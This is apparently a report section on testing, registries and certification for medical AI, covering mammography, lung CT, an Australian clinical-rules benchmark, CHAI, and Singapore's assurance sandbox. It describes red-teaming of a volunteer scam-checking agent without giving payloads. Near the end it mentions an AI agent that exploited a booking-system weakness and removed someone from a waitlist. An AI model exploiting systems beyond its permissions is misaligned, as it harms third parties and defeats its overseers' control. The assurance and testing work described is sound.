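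Google's experience with a different mammography tool shows how much testing at a live site can add. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a first test on the past mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The women were an ordinary screening population, followed for 39 months so that cancers found later also counted. The AI caught 54% of these cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower. The researchers, many of them from Google, then ran the tool at 12 sites, where nobody acted on its answers.

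At the live sites, it flagged far too many women. After about two weeks the team changed the threshold:

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team had set the original threshold with images from 2016, and by 2023 the images had changed. Scanners may be part of the reason. In the older data, the tool recalled 10.9% of women scanned with a newer model and 6.3% of women scanned with an older model by the same manufacturer.

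A central test could easily have missed this fault. The usual summary of a tool's accuracy is the chance that it scores a random cancer case higher than a random healthy one. That chance was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, because the tool still ranked cases correctly and only the cut-off was in the wrong place.

The team noticed the problem by counting recalls, without waiting to learn who had cancer. A small clinic could do this too. If the rural clinic's X-ray tool suddenly flagged three times as many patients as before, staff could see that something had changed without a radiologist. The clinic cannot know by itself how many flags are normal for the product, but the organiser of a shared scheme could tell it. The count is only a warning sign, because a tool can flag the usual number of patients but the wrong ones. Checking whether it flags the right patients takes a long time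 at one site because cancers are rare. Screening detected only 73 among the 9,266 women in the live study.

### German plans for reference scans

Germany has allowed CT scans for lung cancer screening since 2024 and requires providers to use software that helps find and measure suspicious spots. Hahn, May and colleagues (2025), in *Anforderungen an die Qualitätssicherung von KI-Modellen für die Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung* ("Requirements for quality assurance of AI models for early detection of lung cancer"), point out that buyers can hardly tell good software from bad. Each manufacturer chooses its own test data, so the published results are not comparable. Buyers cannot rely on the European CE mark either, because, as a German court has held, it certifies conformity with the rules and does not guarantee quality. Other researchers compared two products and found that the products differed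 noticeably in the spots they detected and the volumes they measured.

Hahn and colleagues propose that an independent body test all products on one reference dataset. The dataset would contain real screening scans, including some with proven cancers, as well as physical models and simulated spots. To make a simulated spot, a computer inserts a shape of known size into a real scan of a healthy lung.

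The test cases include simulated spots because measuring a spot matters as much as detecting it, and nobody knows the exact volume of a spot inside a living patient. Doctors decide what to do next partly from how fast a spot grows. If a tool measures an unchanged spot as 10% too small in one scan and 10% too large in the next, it will report growth of 22% (1.1/0.9). A tool that always measures 10% too large would get the growth right, so a good test has to check whether errors are consistent as well as how big they are.

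Artificial test material can give misleading results, as laboratories found when a test fluid made good glucose meters disagree. Similarly, a simulated spot has an exactly known size, but software may not treat it like a real one. Using both simulated and real cases is sensible because each makes up for the other's weakness.

The organisers would keep updating the dataset as patients and scanners change. These updates, along with independent testing, would also make it harder for manufacturers to tune a product to known cases. The results could then inform guidelines, calls for tenders and official approvals.

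This would be product testing, and a small radiology practice would not need to join. It could read the results before buying, which may be the cheapest help that any scheme can give a site without experts. The practice would still not know whether the software worked with its own scanner. The German Radiological Society supports the plan, which is still only a proposal. Hahn and colleagues describe the money and equipment it needs as a lasting investment in good and cost-effective screening.

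### Language models and Australian rules

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested the language models that medical software companies build into their products. It has 142 short questions about rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which vaccines a patient should get, when the state subsidises a medicine, and what a doctor may bill. Each question has one correct answer, and a computer marks a model's answer as right only if every part matches the key.

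The 28 models answered each question twice, first without help and then with the text of the relevant rule. Without the rule, they answered between 51.5% (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick) and 92.7% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro) of the questions correctly. With the rule, every model scored at least 90% on the questions that allowed a comparison. In 86% of the cases where a model answered a question incorrectly at least once, it was wrong without the rule and right with it.

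One question was about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. Without help, all 28 models got it wrong, and 25 of them gave the old recommendation. When Epstein supplied the new text, all 28 got it right. In a separate trial, ten of the models could search the web, and all ten improved, scoring between 84% and 95%.

A test of the model alone can therefore be misleading about the product a clinic uses. A single model's score could change by as much as 36 percentage points depending on whether it had the relevant rule. A weak model may do well in a product that looks up the current rule first, and a strong one may do badly if the product gives it last year's rule, though Epstein did not test outdated rules.

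Epstein suggests regulating the model as an ingredient of medical software, as Australia does with certain medicines, which may contain only substances from a permitted list. Companies could use any model that met a minimum standard on local rules, but someone would still have to evaluate the finished product. This division of work seems reasonable, because one body could test each model once for the whole country and clinics would benefit without doing anything. But if models had to meet the standard on their own, it might exclude some cheap models that are adequate when the product supplies the rules.

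Keeping the benchmark's answer key correct is also hard. One question asked how long a teenager who has had rheumatic fever should take preventive medicine. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 article, but the national guideline changed in 2020. Nineteen models gave the current answer and were marked wrong until Epstein corrected the key in October 2026. Consensus among models would not have been a reliable alternative to the key, since on a billing question eight of nine models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official source. One general practitioner wrote all the answers, and two colleagues have not yet carried out their planned review.

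The scoring counts "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer, which is worth copying because staff can look up the answer when a tool declines, but may never notice a confident mistake. The model Kimi K2.6 got only 62% of the questions right, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but it gave slightly fewer confident wrong answers (24% against 26%) because it declined to answer 15% of the time.

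Epstein did the work without outside funding and owns a consultancy that could sell advice on checking medical AI. Epstein raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing early results. The change did not affect the verdict, because the best model's true score could be above or below either mark.

AusClinBench tests models, so clinics cannot join it. Most clinics could not look up their own tool's score either, because, in Epstein's experience, software companies rarely tell a practice which model they use. A clinic could do a simple site assessment by asking Epstein for the 30 public questions and typing them into its own product. If the product got 27 right, its true score on such questions could be from about 74% to 97%. That range is too wide for a pass mark, but the clinic would find out whether its product repeatedly gave outdated rules.

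### A British pilot for digital slides

UK NEQAS, which organises EQA for laboratories in Britain and abroad, has been developing a scheme for digital pathology, in which laboratories scan glass slides of tissue so that specialists can examine them on a screen. Mitchell, in *The challenges of creating an EQA scheme for digital pathology*, explains that accredited laboratories must take part in EQA or a similar comparison for every test they provide, including those that use digital slides, but that no suitable scheme existed. Mitchell manages the new scheme, which was then in a "pre-pilot" phase. UK NEQAS's *Digital Pathology Imaging Pilot April 2025* invited qualified laboratory scientists to Newcastle as assessors for a round that month.

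In the pilot, human assessors evaluate laboratories' digital imaging. They do not evaluate software products, and UK NEQAS does not present the pilot as a test of AI. It could still help laboratories that use AI, because a tool may misread a slide that is badly stained or out of focus. Such a scheme should suit a small laboratory that scans its own slides, but a pilot is too early a stage to show what taking part would cost or what problems it would detect.

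### Pooling results from routine use

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional society, started a registry called Assess-AI in late 2024 that collects results from ordinary work instead of sending out test cases. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site sends the AI tool's results, the radiologist's written report, the patient's demographic details, and technical data about the scan. A program on the site's own computers prepares the data. The site must remove anything that identifies the patient, except the date of the scan.

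To learn what the radiologist found, ACR has a language model read each report and answer a question such as whether the radiologist reports bleeding in the brain. If the AI tool's result matches that answer, the case counts as concordant. The site receives its agreement rate over time, along with the national rate and the rate for similar sites, such as other rural ones.

Staff can also open the cases where the AI's answer and the report disagree. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) explain in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that a reviewer at the site sees both alongside the image and can tell ACR why they differ. They suggest checking the figures monthly. If agreement fell just after a software upgrade to one scanner, for instance, staff could filter the results by scanner and discuss the change with the vendor. Coombs and Nierengarten work for ACR, and the article describes how the registry should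 work but does not measure whether it has improved care.

Because the registry uses the site's own cases, it can reveal faults that testing on ready-made images would miss, such as those caused by the scanner or the local patients. Its weakness is that it judges the tool against the radiologist's report, which ACR calls "surrogate" truth. If the radiologist and the tool both miss a cancer, the case counts as agreement. If only the tool finds it, the tool appears wrong until somebody reviews the case. If the radiologist has seen the tool's answer, automation bias may also increase agreement without making either more accurate. The language model can also misread a report.

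Agreement can be high even when a tool is useless. Suppose the rural clinic takes 2,000 chest X-rays a year, and 20 of them show a collapsed lung. Its tool misses 4 of these and raises 40 false alarms, so it agrees with the radiologist on 97.8% of the X-rays. A tool that never flagged anything would disagree only on the 20 collapsed lungs and score 99%. As with test cases, sites need to count misses and false alarms separately.

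A dozen uses of AI were eligible in May 2026, according to an ACR statement reprinted by The ICE Community. They include detecting collapsed lungs, so the rural clinic could take part if a radiologist later reported on its X-rays. Without those reports, the clinic would have nothing to compare the tool's results with.

Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were fully connected at an early stage and dozens more were signing up or being set up. National averages from so few participants would mostly describe those participants. ACR's chief executive told the magazine that small and rural practices should have the same access as large ones. The early members of a related programme, ARCH-AI, were mostly large, with 965 facilities across 22 health systems, an average of about 44 each.

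The price depends on the number of radiologists and imaging locations. An organisation with up to five of each pays $1,500, and one with more than 55 of each pays $12,500. Newcomers to ACR's registries also pay a one-time fee of $500. ACR does not state whether the main fee is yearly. Small sites pay the most per location, much as small laboratories pay the most per test under CLIA. A clinic with one location pays $1,500 for it, while a system with sixty pays at most about $208 for each. Small sites also need someone to connect the computer systems and review the disagreements. Coombs and colleagues expect most of this work when a site starts and when it changes its scanner or AI version.

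ACR represents radiologists and runs a registry that treats their reports as the right answer, so it has little reason to draw attention to their errors. Developers have an interest in the data too. When ACR launched the registry, it said developers could also get reports on how their tools performed.

ARCH-AI is a form of process certification in which ACR recognises sites that declare they have suitable arrangements for choosing, testing and monitoring AI. In December 2026 ACR announced a full accreditation programme, which will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will assess staff training, security, monitoring and whether a site tests its tools locally before use. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) encourages departments to report new AI tools to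 a voluntary national register. The register can show which departments use which tools, but it does not measure how well the tools work.

Registries and shared test cases could be combined fairly easily. Once a site had connected its systems to Assess-AI, ACR could send it twenty X-rays with confirmed diagnoses every few months and collect the tool's answers through the same connection. The test cases would add little work for a small clinic, because most of the effort is in setting up the connection.

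## Assurance laboratories and certification for American hospitals

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and patient advocates, wanted independent assurance laboratories to test medical AI. In December 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of them in the medical journal JAMA. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Assurance labs urgently needed as healthcare AI expands*, they called the laboratories a "shared resource" and worried that hospitals with unequal means would not benefit equally from AI.

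Even large hospital groups found testing hard. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (November 2024) that he knew of no American health system that could do the validation AI needs. Sanford Health, which has 48 medical centres and more than 200 clinics, had its own analysts test each new AI product. Axios judged that smaller systems could hardly sustain this.

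CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* said the laboratories would measure a product's accuracy, compare its results for different groups of patients, simulate its installation, study whether staff could use it, and monitor it afterwards. CHAI planned to certify the laboratories under ISO 17025, a standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, and to make their results public. It named rural clinics among the intended users because many lack the expertise to test AI themselves.

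The plan did not settle who would pay. CHAI members in one discussion agreed that a developer should pay for a test before FDA review, according to Fierce Healthcare's trade news report *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. But many algorithms never go to the FDA. Some of the most prolific developers are large academic hospitals, and it was unclear whether they would use an outside laboratory for tools they built themselves.

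### How a test works

CHAI took 16 months to certify its first testing partnership. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes the partnership between a software company, BeeKeeperAI, and two medical schools with patient data, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The partners began by testing models for chronic heart failure.

The hospitals cannot simply send patients' records to a developer, and the developer does not want to hand over its model. BeeKeeperAI therefore runs a protected computing environment where the model can process the records without either side seeing what belongs to the other. The developer first specifies the data it needs, such as laboratory results or scans. The medical schools select matching records from a master dataset they have already prepared. The model then processes them, and the developer receives a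 report on the model's performance.

BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said a simple test could take a week or two. The developer pays, and the price depends on the kind of data, how long the developer needs access and how complex the model is. Blum did not give any prices.

The developer also decides whether anyone else sees the result. Hill (2025), in *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook*, sets out the rules for certified providers, which differ from the original plan in several ways:

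| | Plan for assurance laboratories | Handbook for certified providers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | No commercial conflicts | Providers disclose and minimise them |
| Results | Public | Public only if the customer agrees |
| Main outside standard | ISO 17025, on testing laboratories | SOC 2, on data security |

Even CHAI sees the results only if the customer agrees in writing. Providers that sell validation reports must use CHAI's testing methods and may not accept payments that depend on a particular result. But a provider that breaks the conflict-of-interest policy, even wilfully, gets only a written warning the first time. After a second violation, CHAI removes the provider from its list for three months.

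A developer that chooses which test results to publish can make a weak product look good. Suppose a model detects 80% of patients with heart failure, and each test includes 50 such patients. In about 19% of tests, it will detect at least 43 of them (86%) by luck. If the developer pays for four separate tests and publishes only the best, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.81⁴) of getting a figure of 86% or more to publish. The handbook forbids providers to report data selectively, but the developer can still keep the other three tests private. CHAI could make this much harder by listing every test publicly when it begins.

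The choice of data matters just as much. The handbook requires the provider to show that the records match the developer's specification, so a developer could specify patients with complete records and no other diseases. A hospital reading the result would need to see that specification too.

Fierce Healthcare describes the heart failure data as nationally representative, but both medical schools are in large eastern cities. CHAI hoped to add about 30 health systems across the country, though its early candidates included none in the Mountain West, the Pacific Northwest or the Southwest. The providers also could not test a product on a hospital's own data, so the rural clinic would still have had to check its own installation for a wrong threshold or a faulty data feed.

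### How many laboratories opened

CHAI had certified two providers by October 2025, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* (Becker's Hospital Review). The second was Citadel AI, which sells software for testing and monitoring AI systems (CHAI, *Citadel AI*). ModelOp (2025) announced in November that it had also been certified. Its software helps hospitals keep track of their AI, and CHAI lists it as a yearly subscription priced by the number of models. Of the three, only the BeeKeeperAI partnership closely resembles the laboratories in the original plan.

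When that partnership opened, it was testing no models and had none waiting. Blum said that start-ups often claim to be ready for a test too early, while others are already selling their product and another validation "could create waves for them". It is unclear how many models the certified providers have tested since. In its summary of 2025, CHAI reported more than 1,000 active working group members and 650 people at its meetings, but these figures measure interest in CHAI rather than testing.

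CHAI had dropped the laboratory plan by early 2025, according to DistilINFO's *CHAI’s AI Healthcare Promise Meets Reality*, which summarises a Fierce Healthcare investigation. In that investigation, *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, one executive who had worked closely with CHAI said it had "thus far failed to deliver". CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said it had wrongly assumed that hospitals most wanted tests before they bought a product, when they were more worried about monitoring the AI they had already installed.

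That may be true of the hospitals CHAI heard from, but the design gave developers little reason to take part. A developer had to pay for a test that might embarrass it, while the benefit went mostly to hospitals. Large hospitals could change this by refusing to buy untested products. A rural clinic lacks that power, but it would benefit from any test a larger customer demanded if the result was public.

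Large health systems among CHAI's members, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million to help fund it, according to DistilINFO. Mount Sinai, one of the hospitals that supply the test data, has also invested in BeeKeeperAI. It therefore gains if developers buy more tests, which gives it a reason to keep them happy.

### The dispute over capture

CHAI's founding partners included Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the insurer UnitedHealth and several large hospital groups. Critics feared that these organisations would use the laboratories to hold back smaller competitors. At a House hearing described by Fox in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI. She noted that Mayo Clinic, which employed some of CHAI's leaders, had more than 200 AI deployments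 of its own, and said the arrangement did not "pass the smell test". Jeff Shuren of the FDA replied that the agency might consider anything useful that CHAI produced, but that neither organisation worked for the other.

In December 2024, Miller-Meeks and three other Republicans asked HHS to withdraw its support for the laboratories. They objected particularly to laboratories that would charge fees and consist of competing companies. Their letter went to Micky Tripathi, one of two federal officials who held non-voting seats on CHAI's board until they resigned, citing conflicts of interest.

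The Trump administration went further in October 2025, when Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, accused the previous administration of outsourcing regulation to CHAI and its "Big Tech backers". Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that O'Neill had heard from people in the industry that start-ups felt they had to join CHAI. He said nobody should feel compelled to submit work to "the analysis of their competitors". Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, warned of a "regulatory cartel".

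Anderson answered that CHAI had no regulatory role and that membership and testing were voluntary. About 700 of its 3,000 members were start-ups, and no company could have more than one seat in a working group. CHAI's model cards, short public descriptions of AI products, did not require developers to reveal trade secrets. Anderson also argued that hospitals needed the information on the cards because they and their doctors, not the vendor, are ultimately liable when they use a model.

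The number of start-ups in CHAI does not settle whether it favours larger organisations. A small company might join because CHAI helps it understand its customers, or because it fears losing them if it stays out. Founding partners also had guaranteed seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors, while start-ups did not. But some critics had interests of their own, since investors in start-ups may profit from having fewer checks. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, wrote that large corporations could seize the market "under the guise of safety".

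Because developers can keep their results private, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the tests treat competitors unfairly. Critics worried about tests that were too hard on small developers, but a small clinic has more reason to worry about tests that are too easy on any developer. The handbook points to this second danger. A developer that pays for the test, specifies the data and can hide the result has much of the influence that polluting plants had over their auditors in Gujarat.

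DistilINFO reports that Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI soon after the attacks of October 2025, while Anderson said that no health-care provider had left. CHAI now presents itself more as a champion of hospitals and community clinics. These changes reduce the influence of Microsoft and Amazon, but they do not change who pays for a test or who can publish the result.

### Certificates for organisations

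CHAI had meanwhile begun to work on a different kind of check with the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals. The Joint Commission (2025) announced in June 2025 that they would develop guidance and a certification programme. They published the guidance that September, and the Joint Commission launched the certificate, called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, in June 2026.

The programme certifies processes in five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, AI monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. It does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

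An applicant needs a written AI policy for the whole organisation. In a summary of the requirements, the lawyer Tonoc Bonilla (2026) explains that the policy must define which tools it covers and what staff may and may not do with them. The standards also cover staff training and the protection of patients' data. According to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026), reviewers may ask how the organisation finds and reduces bias in its algorithms, and whether it helps patients understand how it uses AI in their care.

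Small organisations get some help with this work from playbooks that CHAI released days before the launch, which contain guidance, tools and examples. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists their eight subjects, which include assessing risks, managing outside suppliers, and looking after an AI tool from purchase to retirement. More than 100 organisations, including community health centres, contributed to the playbooks, and users can adapt them to their own circumstances. In a clinic with five employees, though, one person might have to handle most of these subjects.

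Sources differ on which small sites can apply. Fierce Healthcare reports that any health-care organisation can, even if the Joint Commission does not accredit it. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), the programme's leaders present it as suitable for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. But 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification* names only hospitals, critical access hospitals and health systems. An independent clinic would need to ask whether it is eligible before it began to prepare. It would also need to ask the price, which reports of the launch do not give.

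Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, was the first organisation to earn the certificate. It announced this on 29 July, less than two months after the launch. *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the network already had a formal system for governing AI, which it had been refining for years. Its experience is therefore little guide to how much work a clinic without such a system would face. The network's announcement describes how it evaluates and monitors AI but gives no error rate for any tool and mentions no faults that the reviewers found.

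URAC, another independent accreditor, started a programme for health-care AI in 2025 and accredited its first three organisations in August 2026. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) lists them as Guidehealth, which runs software for managing patients' care, the AI consultancy RediMinds, and the specialty pharmacy SandsRx. Guidehealth and RediMinds develop and use AI. None of the three is a hospital or a rural clinic, and the cost of accreditation is unclear.

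URAC's review led RediMinds to adopt formal rules about "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval, and to restrict what data employees could enter into public language models. RediMinds also disclosed more about its AI. A clinic could adopt such rules without any knowledge of statistics, and they could prevent a serious leak of patients' records, but they would not measure how often its X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung.

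### What a certificate says about errors

Two clinics could deserve the same certificate even if one clinic's tool misses 5% of collapsed lungs and the other's misses 20%. The certificate would give a patient some reason to believe that both clinics train their staff, know who is responsible for the tool and have a plan for dealing with errors.

The Joint Commission's standards cover monitoring, so a certified clinic should be looking for errors. But a small clinic can monitor its tool faithfully and still learn very little. With twenty collapsed lungs a year, it would see about five each quarter. A tool that misses 20% of cases would catch all five in about 33% of quarters (0.8⁵), while one that misses only 5% would miss at least one in about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If the clinic investigated every miss, it would often overlook the worse tool and sometimes investigate the better one.

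A clinic may also fail to follow its written procedures. Maryland General's laboratory held an accreditation "with distinction" while its control samples were failing. A visiting reviewer can confirm that a clinic has a monitoring policy and some completed forms, but to check the forms' accuracy, the reviewer would have to compare some of them with the tool's stored outputs and with what later happened to the patients.

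Laboratory accreditation has an advantage here because laboratories accredited by CAP must also take part in proficiency testing or check their accuracy in another way. The Joint Commission could similarly ask applicants for results from shared test cases or from a registry such as Assess-AI. A small clinic could then meet part of the monitoring standard by joining a scheme instead of designing its own study. Certification would still cover what test cases miss, such as whether anybody answers the tool's alarms at night.

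### State testing programmes

By late 2026, Anderson was also making the case for state AI sandboxes. In a 2 December interview with Hughes (2026), *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, he argued that the biggest obstacle for medical AI was a lack of proof that the tools work, more than a lack of policy. A sandbox lets developers try out an AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes for a use that the law would otherwise prohibit. Manatt, a law and consulting firm, expected in *Testing the Future of AI* that such programmes would spread in 2026.

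States have been much more active than the federal government. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of the year. By the end of July, 33 had become law in 22 states. Anderson told hospitals to expect a patchwork of rules for the next year or two.

He also said that nobody knows how accurate a tool must be, for example whether 95%, 80% or 70% would be good enough for an algorithm that predicts sepsis. No single accuracy figure would be enough, because where sepsis is rare, a tool that missed every case could still be right about 95% of patients. A state would have to set separate limits on missed cases and false alarms, and these would depend on how many false alarms the staff could handle.

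Utah is already testing a system from Doctronic that helps renew existing prescriptions. It could be valuable in areas with few doctors, where patients may struggle to get an appointment just to continue a medicine. In the current phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot for further discussion because it believes that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Anderson considers renewals relatively low-risk but partly agrees with the board, since a patient's latest blood test may show that the dose should change.

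A pilot like this can show how the tool works with real patients and staff, which a laboratory with stored records cannot. But it needs to be large. If the tool made a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals, the state would have to follow about 3,000 renewals for a 95% chance that at least one occurred. The practitioner would also have to notice the mistake, and someone who has approved hundreds of correct requests may stop reading carefully. The state could test for this by having a second doctor review a random sample without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first doctor's decision.

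Clinics in other states could use the results if Utah published the number and type of errors and the kinds of patients and sites involved. They would learn about the product, but not about their own installation. States may also measure different things, which would let a developer quote whichever result looked best. If Utah eventually lets the system renew prescriptions without a practitioner's approval, the state will lose its main way of detecting errors unless it keeps paying someone to check a sample.

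## Publicly supported AI testing in Singapore and the European Union

Singapore also has an AI sandbox, but it works differently from Utah's. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), it introduces organisations that build or use generative AI, in any industry, to companies that can test it, but offers neither regulatory approval nor a software environment for the tests.

The programme began in February 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The AI Verify Foundation ran it with its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body. Under the rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, an application had to be in use or intended for use. The tester had to be independent of the application's builder and deployer, and had to test the application itself. Testing only the underlying model or reviewing procedures was not enough. The pilot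 was therefore closer to site assessment than to product testing or process certification.

By May 2025 the AI Verify Foundation had paired 17 deployers with 16 testing companies. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and the AI applications came from ten industries. Twelve applications were for the deployers' own staff and five were for outsiders. The foundation groups participants by industry, not size, but they ranged from a major public hospital to a group of volunteers.

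The pilot became a permanent sandbox in July 2025 and has grown slowly. The AI Verify Foundation (2026) counted 30 tested applications in May 2026, and the sandbox's latest group had 13. The total therefore seems to include the pilot's 17, which would leave 13 new tests in ten months. Some of the new participants, such as the recruitment site Jobstreet and the engineering group ST Engineering, are large companies that could probably have found a tester themselves.

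### How a deployer finds and pays a tester

A deployer applies to the AI Verify Foundation, which introduces it to possible testers. The foundation says the deployer and tester then negotiate, and have three months to finish the test and write a case study for publication.

The organisers charge nothing for introductions and advice, but the testing company may charge for its work. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* says this is more likely if the company has already done a free test in the programme. Some testers have covered the cost themselves in the hope of winning customers. A small deployer may therefore get its first test free, but a tester has little reason to repeat it free every year. In 2025 the organisers were working towards paying part of the deployer's bill, and one condition was to be that the test took place in Singapore.

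The deployer and the tester keep the results private, but the published case study describes the method, the difficulties and the work involved. Regulators may observe unless the participant refuses. Because the results are private, deployers have less reason to want an easy test, although they choose the tester and may pay for the test, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. However, other deployers cannot learn which applications did badly, and a customer who reads the case study might assume the application passed.

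Small firms may find another condition harder to meet. Each test must add something new to what the organisers know, such as a type of application or an industry that earlier tests did not cover. The organisers could turn away a shop with an ordinary customer service chatbot because somebody has already tested one like it. This makes sense for a programme meant to develop testing standards, but EQA needs many similar sites.

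### Testing a volunteer group's scam checker

The pilot's most useful example for small organisations is CheckMate, a volunteer group in Singapore. People send it suspicious messages, pictures or links on WhatsApp, and its AI agent searches the web, visits pages and scans links before drafting a verdict. By the time of the pilot, CheckMate had checked more than 5,800 submissions. AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes how the British company Advai tested the agent.

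CheckMate and Advai first agreed on what could go wrong. The agent might make mistakes in ordinary use, or a scammer might change a message slightly so that the agent called it genuine. Someone might also crash the service or trick it into producing harmful text. Advai then sent test messages through a direct connection to CheckMate's system, in three stages:

| Stage | Test messages | Source |
|---|---|---|
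| Ready-made tests | 450 | 400 from two existing collections of attacks, 50 from Advai |
| Tests by experts | 386 | Written by people to attack this service |
| Automated tests | 380, sent 1,112 times in all | Written by a language model that imitated the experts' messages |

In the second stage, Advai looked for ways to make the service fail, and in the third it estimated how often each one would work. It tested text, pictures and captioned pictures separately because the model processes words and images through different components. A simple program extracted CheckMate's verdict from each answer, other software checked for toxic or false content, and people reviewed the results.

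CheckMate withstood many kinds of attack. Advai attributes much of this to the service's design, which checks incoming messages and outgoing answers separately, allows only a narrow range of answers, and does not hold a conversation in which an attacker could keep trying. The case study gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many fake messages got through.

The ready-made tests predicted the service's robustness poorly because CheckMate's own instructions and review steps changed the model's behaviour too much. A small deployer that ran only a free standard test might therefore be falsely reassured, or worry about attacks that its application already blocks.

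Advai spent 137 hours on the work: 6 connecting to the service, 115 on human evaluation and 16 building the automated tests. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $13,700. CheckMate's volunteers also put in a good deal of time. A second round should be cheaper because the connection and the messages already exist, but people would have to repeat at least some of the human evaluation, which took 84% of Advai's hours.

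### What the testers learned

The foundation drew four lessons from the pilot. Deployers should decide early which risks matter to them and expect to create their own test data, because nobody has the right set ready. Testers should examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. They can use language models to mark the results, but people need to check the marking.

Changi General Hospital's test shows why it is useful to check intermediate steps. The hospital's application read reports on colonoscopies (bowel examinations), extracted eight facts such as the number and size of growths, and recommended follow-up according to a medical guideline. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the testing company SoftServe compared both the facts and the recommendations with experts' answers for about 100 past reports. Sometimes the recommendation was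 right even though a fact was wrong, because another fact led to the same advice. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these errors, which could change the advice for another patient.

The work took about 30 hours, less than a quarter of the time Advai spent on CheckMate. But the hospital and SoftServe concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones. If an unusual kind of report makes up 1% of all reports, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none. Several hospitals with similar applications could pool their reports and experts' answers.

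Small firms might manage some of this work alone, since IMDA offers a free starter kit and accompanying free software for testing applications based on language models. The kit covers false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious instructions. Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, one of the testing companies, thought running tests and computing numbers was easy compared with choosing the tests and interpreting the results. Free software does little to help a firm without an expert choose tests or interpret results.

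### Who tests the testers

In May 2026 Singapore announced that it would accredit AI testing companies. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the first five companies received accreditation in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Assessors look at a company's technical competence, track record, capacity and finances.

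The testing companies must renew their accreditation after 12 months but pay no fee, which removes one way they could gain influence over the accreditor. The list helps small deployers avoid incompetent testers. But AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says that an assessment does not cover differences between deployments, risks from connections to other companies' systems, or changes made after the test.

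The foundation could also give the testers a proficiency test. It could send all five companies the same application with ten planted faults and count how many each found. If one found nine and another found four, deployers would learn much more than they do from both companies' accreditation.

On the day it named the five companies, IMDA also released a starter kit for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Testers use the kit to examine how an agent reached its result, including which tools and information the agent used and whether it stayed within its permissions. Chee mentions an Australian agent that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the customer got a place could have counted this as a success.

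### Europe's facilities for developers

The EU appears to have spent much more public money than Singapore, but mostly on testing at an earlier stage. Its Testing and Experimentation Facilities are networks of sites where companies can try out AI and robots in realistic conditions, such as on farms or in hospitals. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* lists four networks, for agriculture and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. Each has a budget of €40–60 million, for a total of more than €220 million. The EU's Digital Europe Programme pays half, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, and the rest comes mainly from other public funds and the sites themselves. There are sites in 16 member states.

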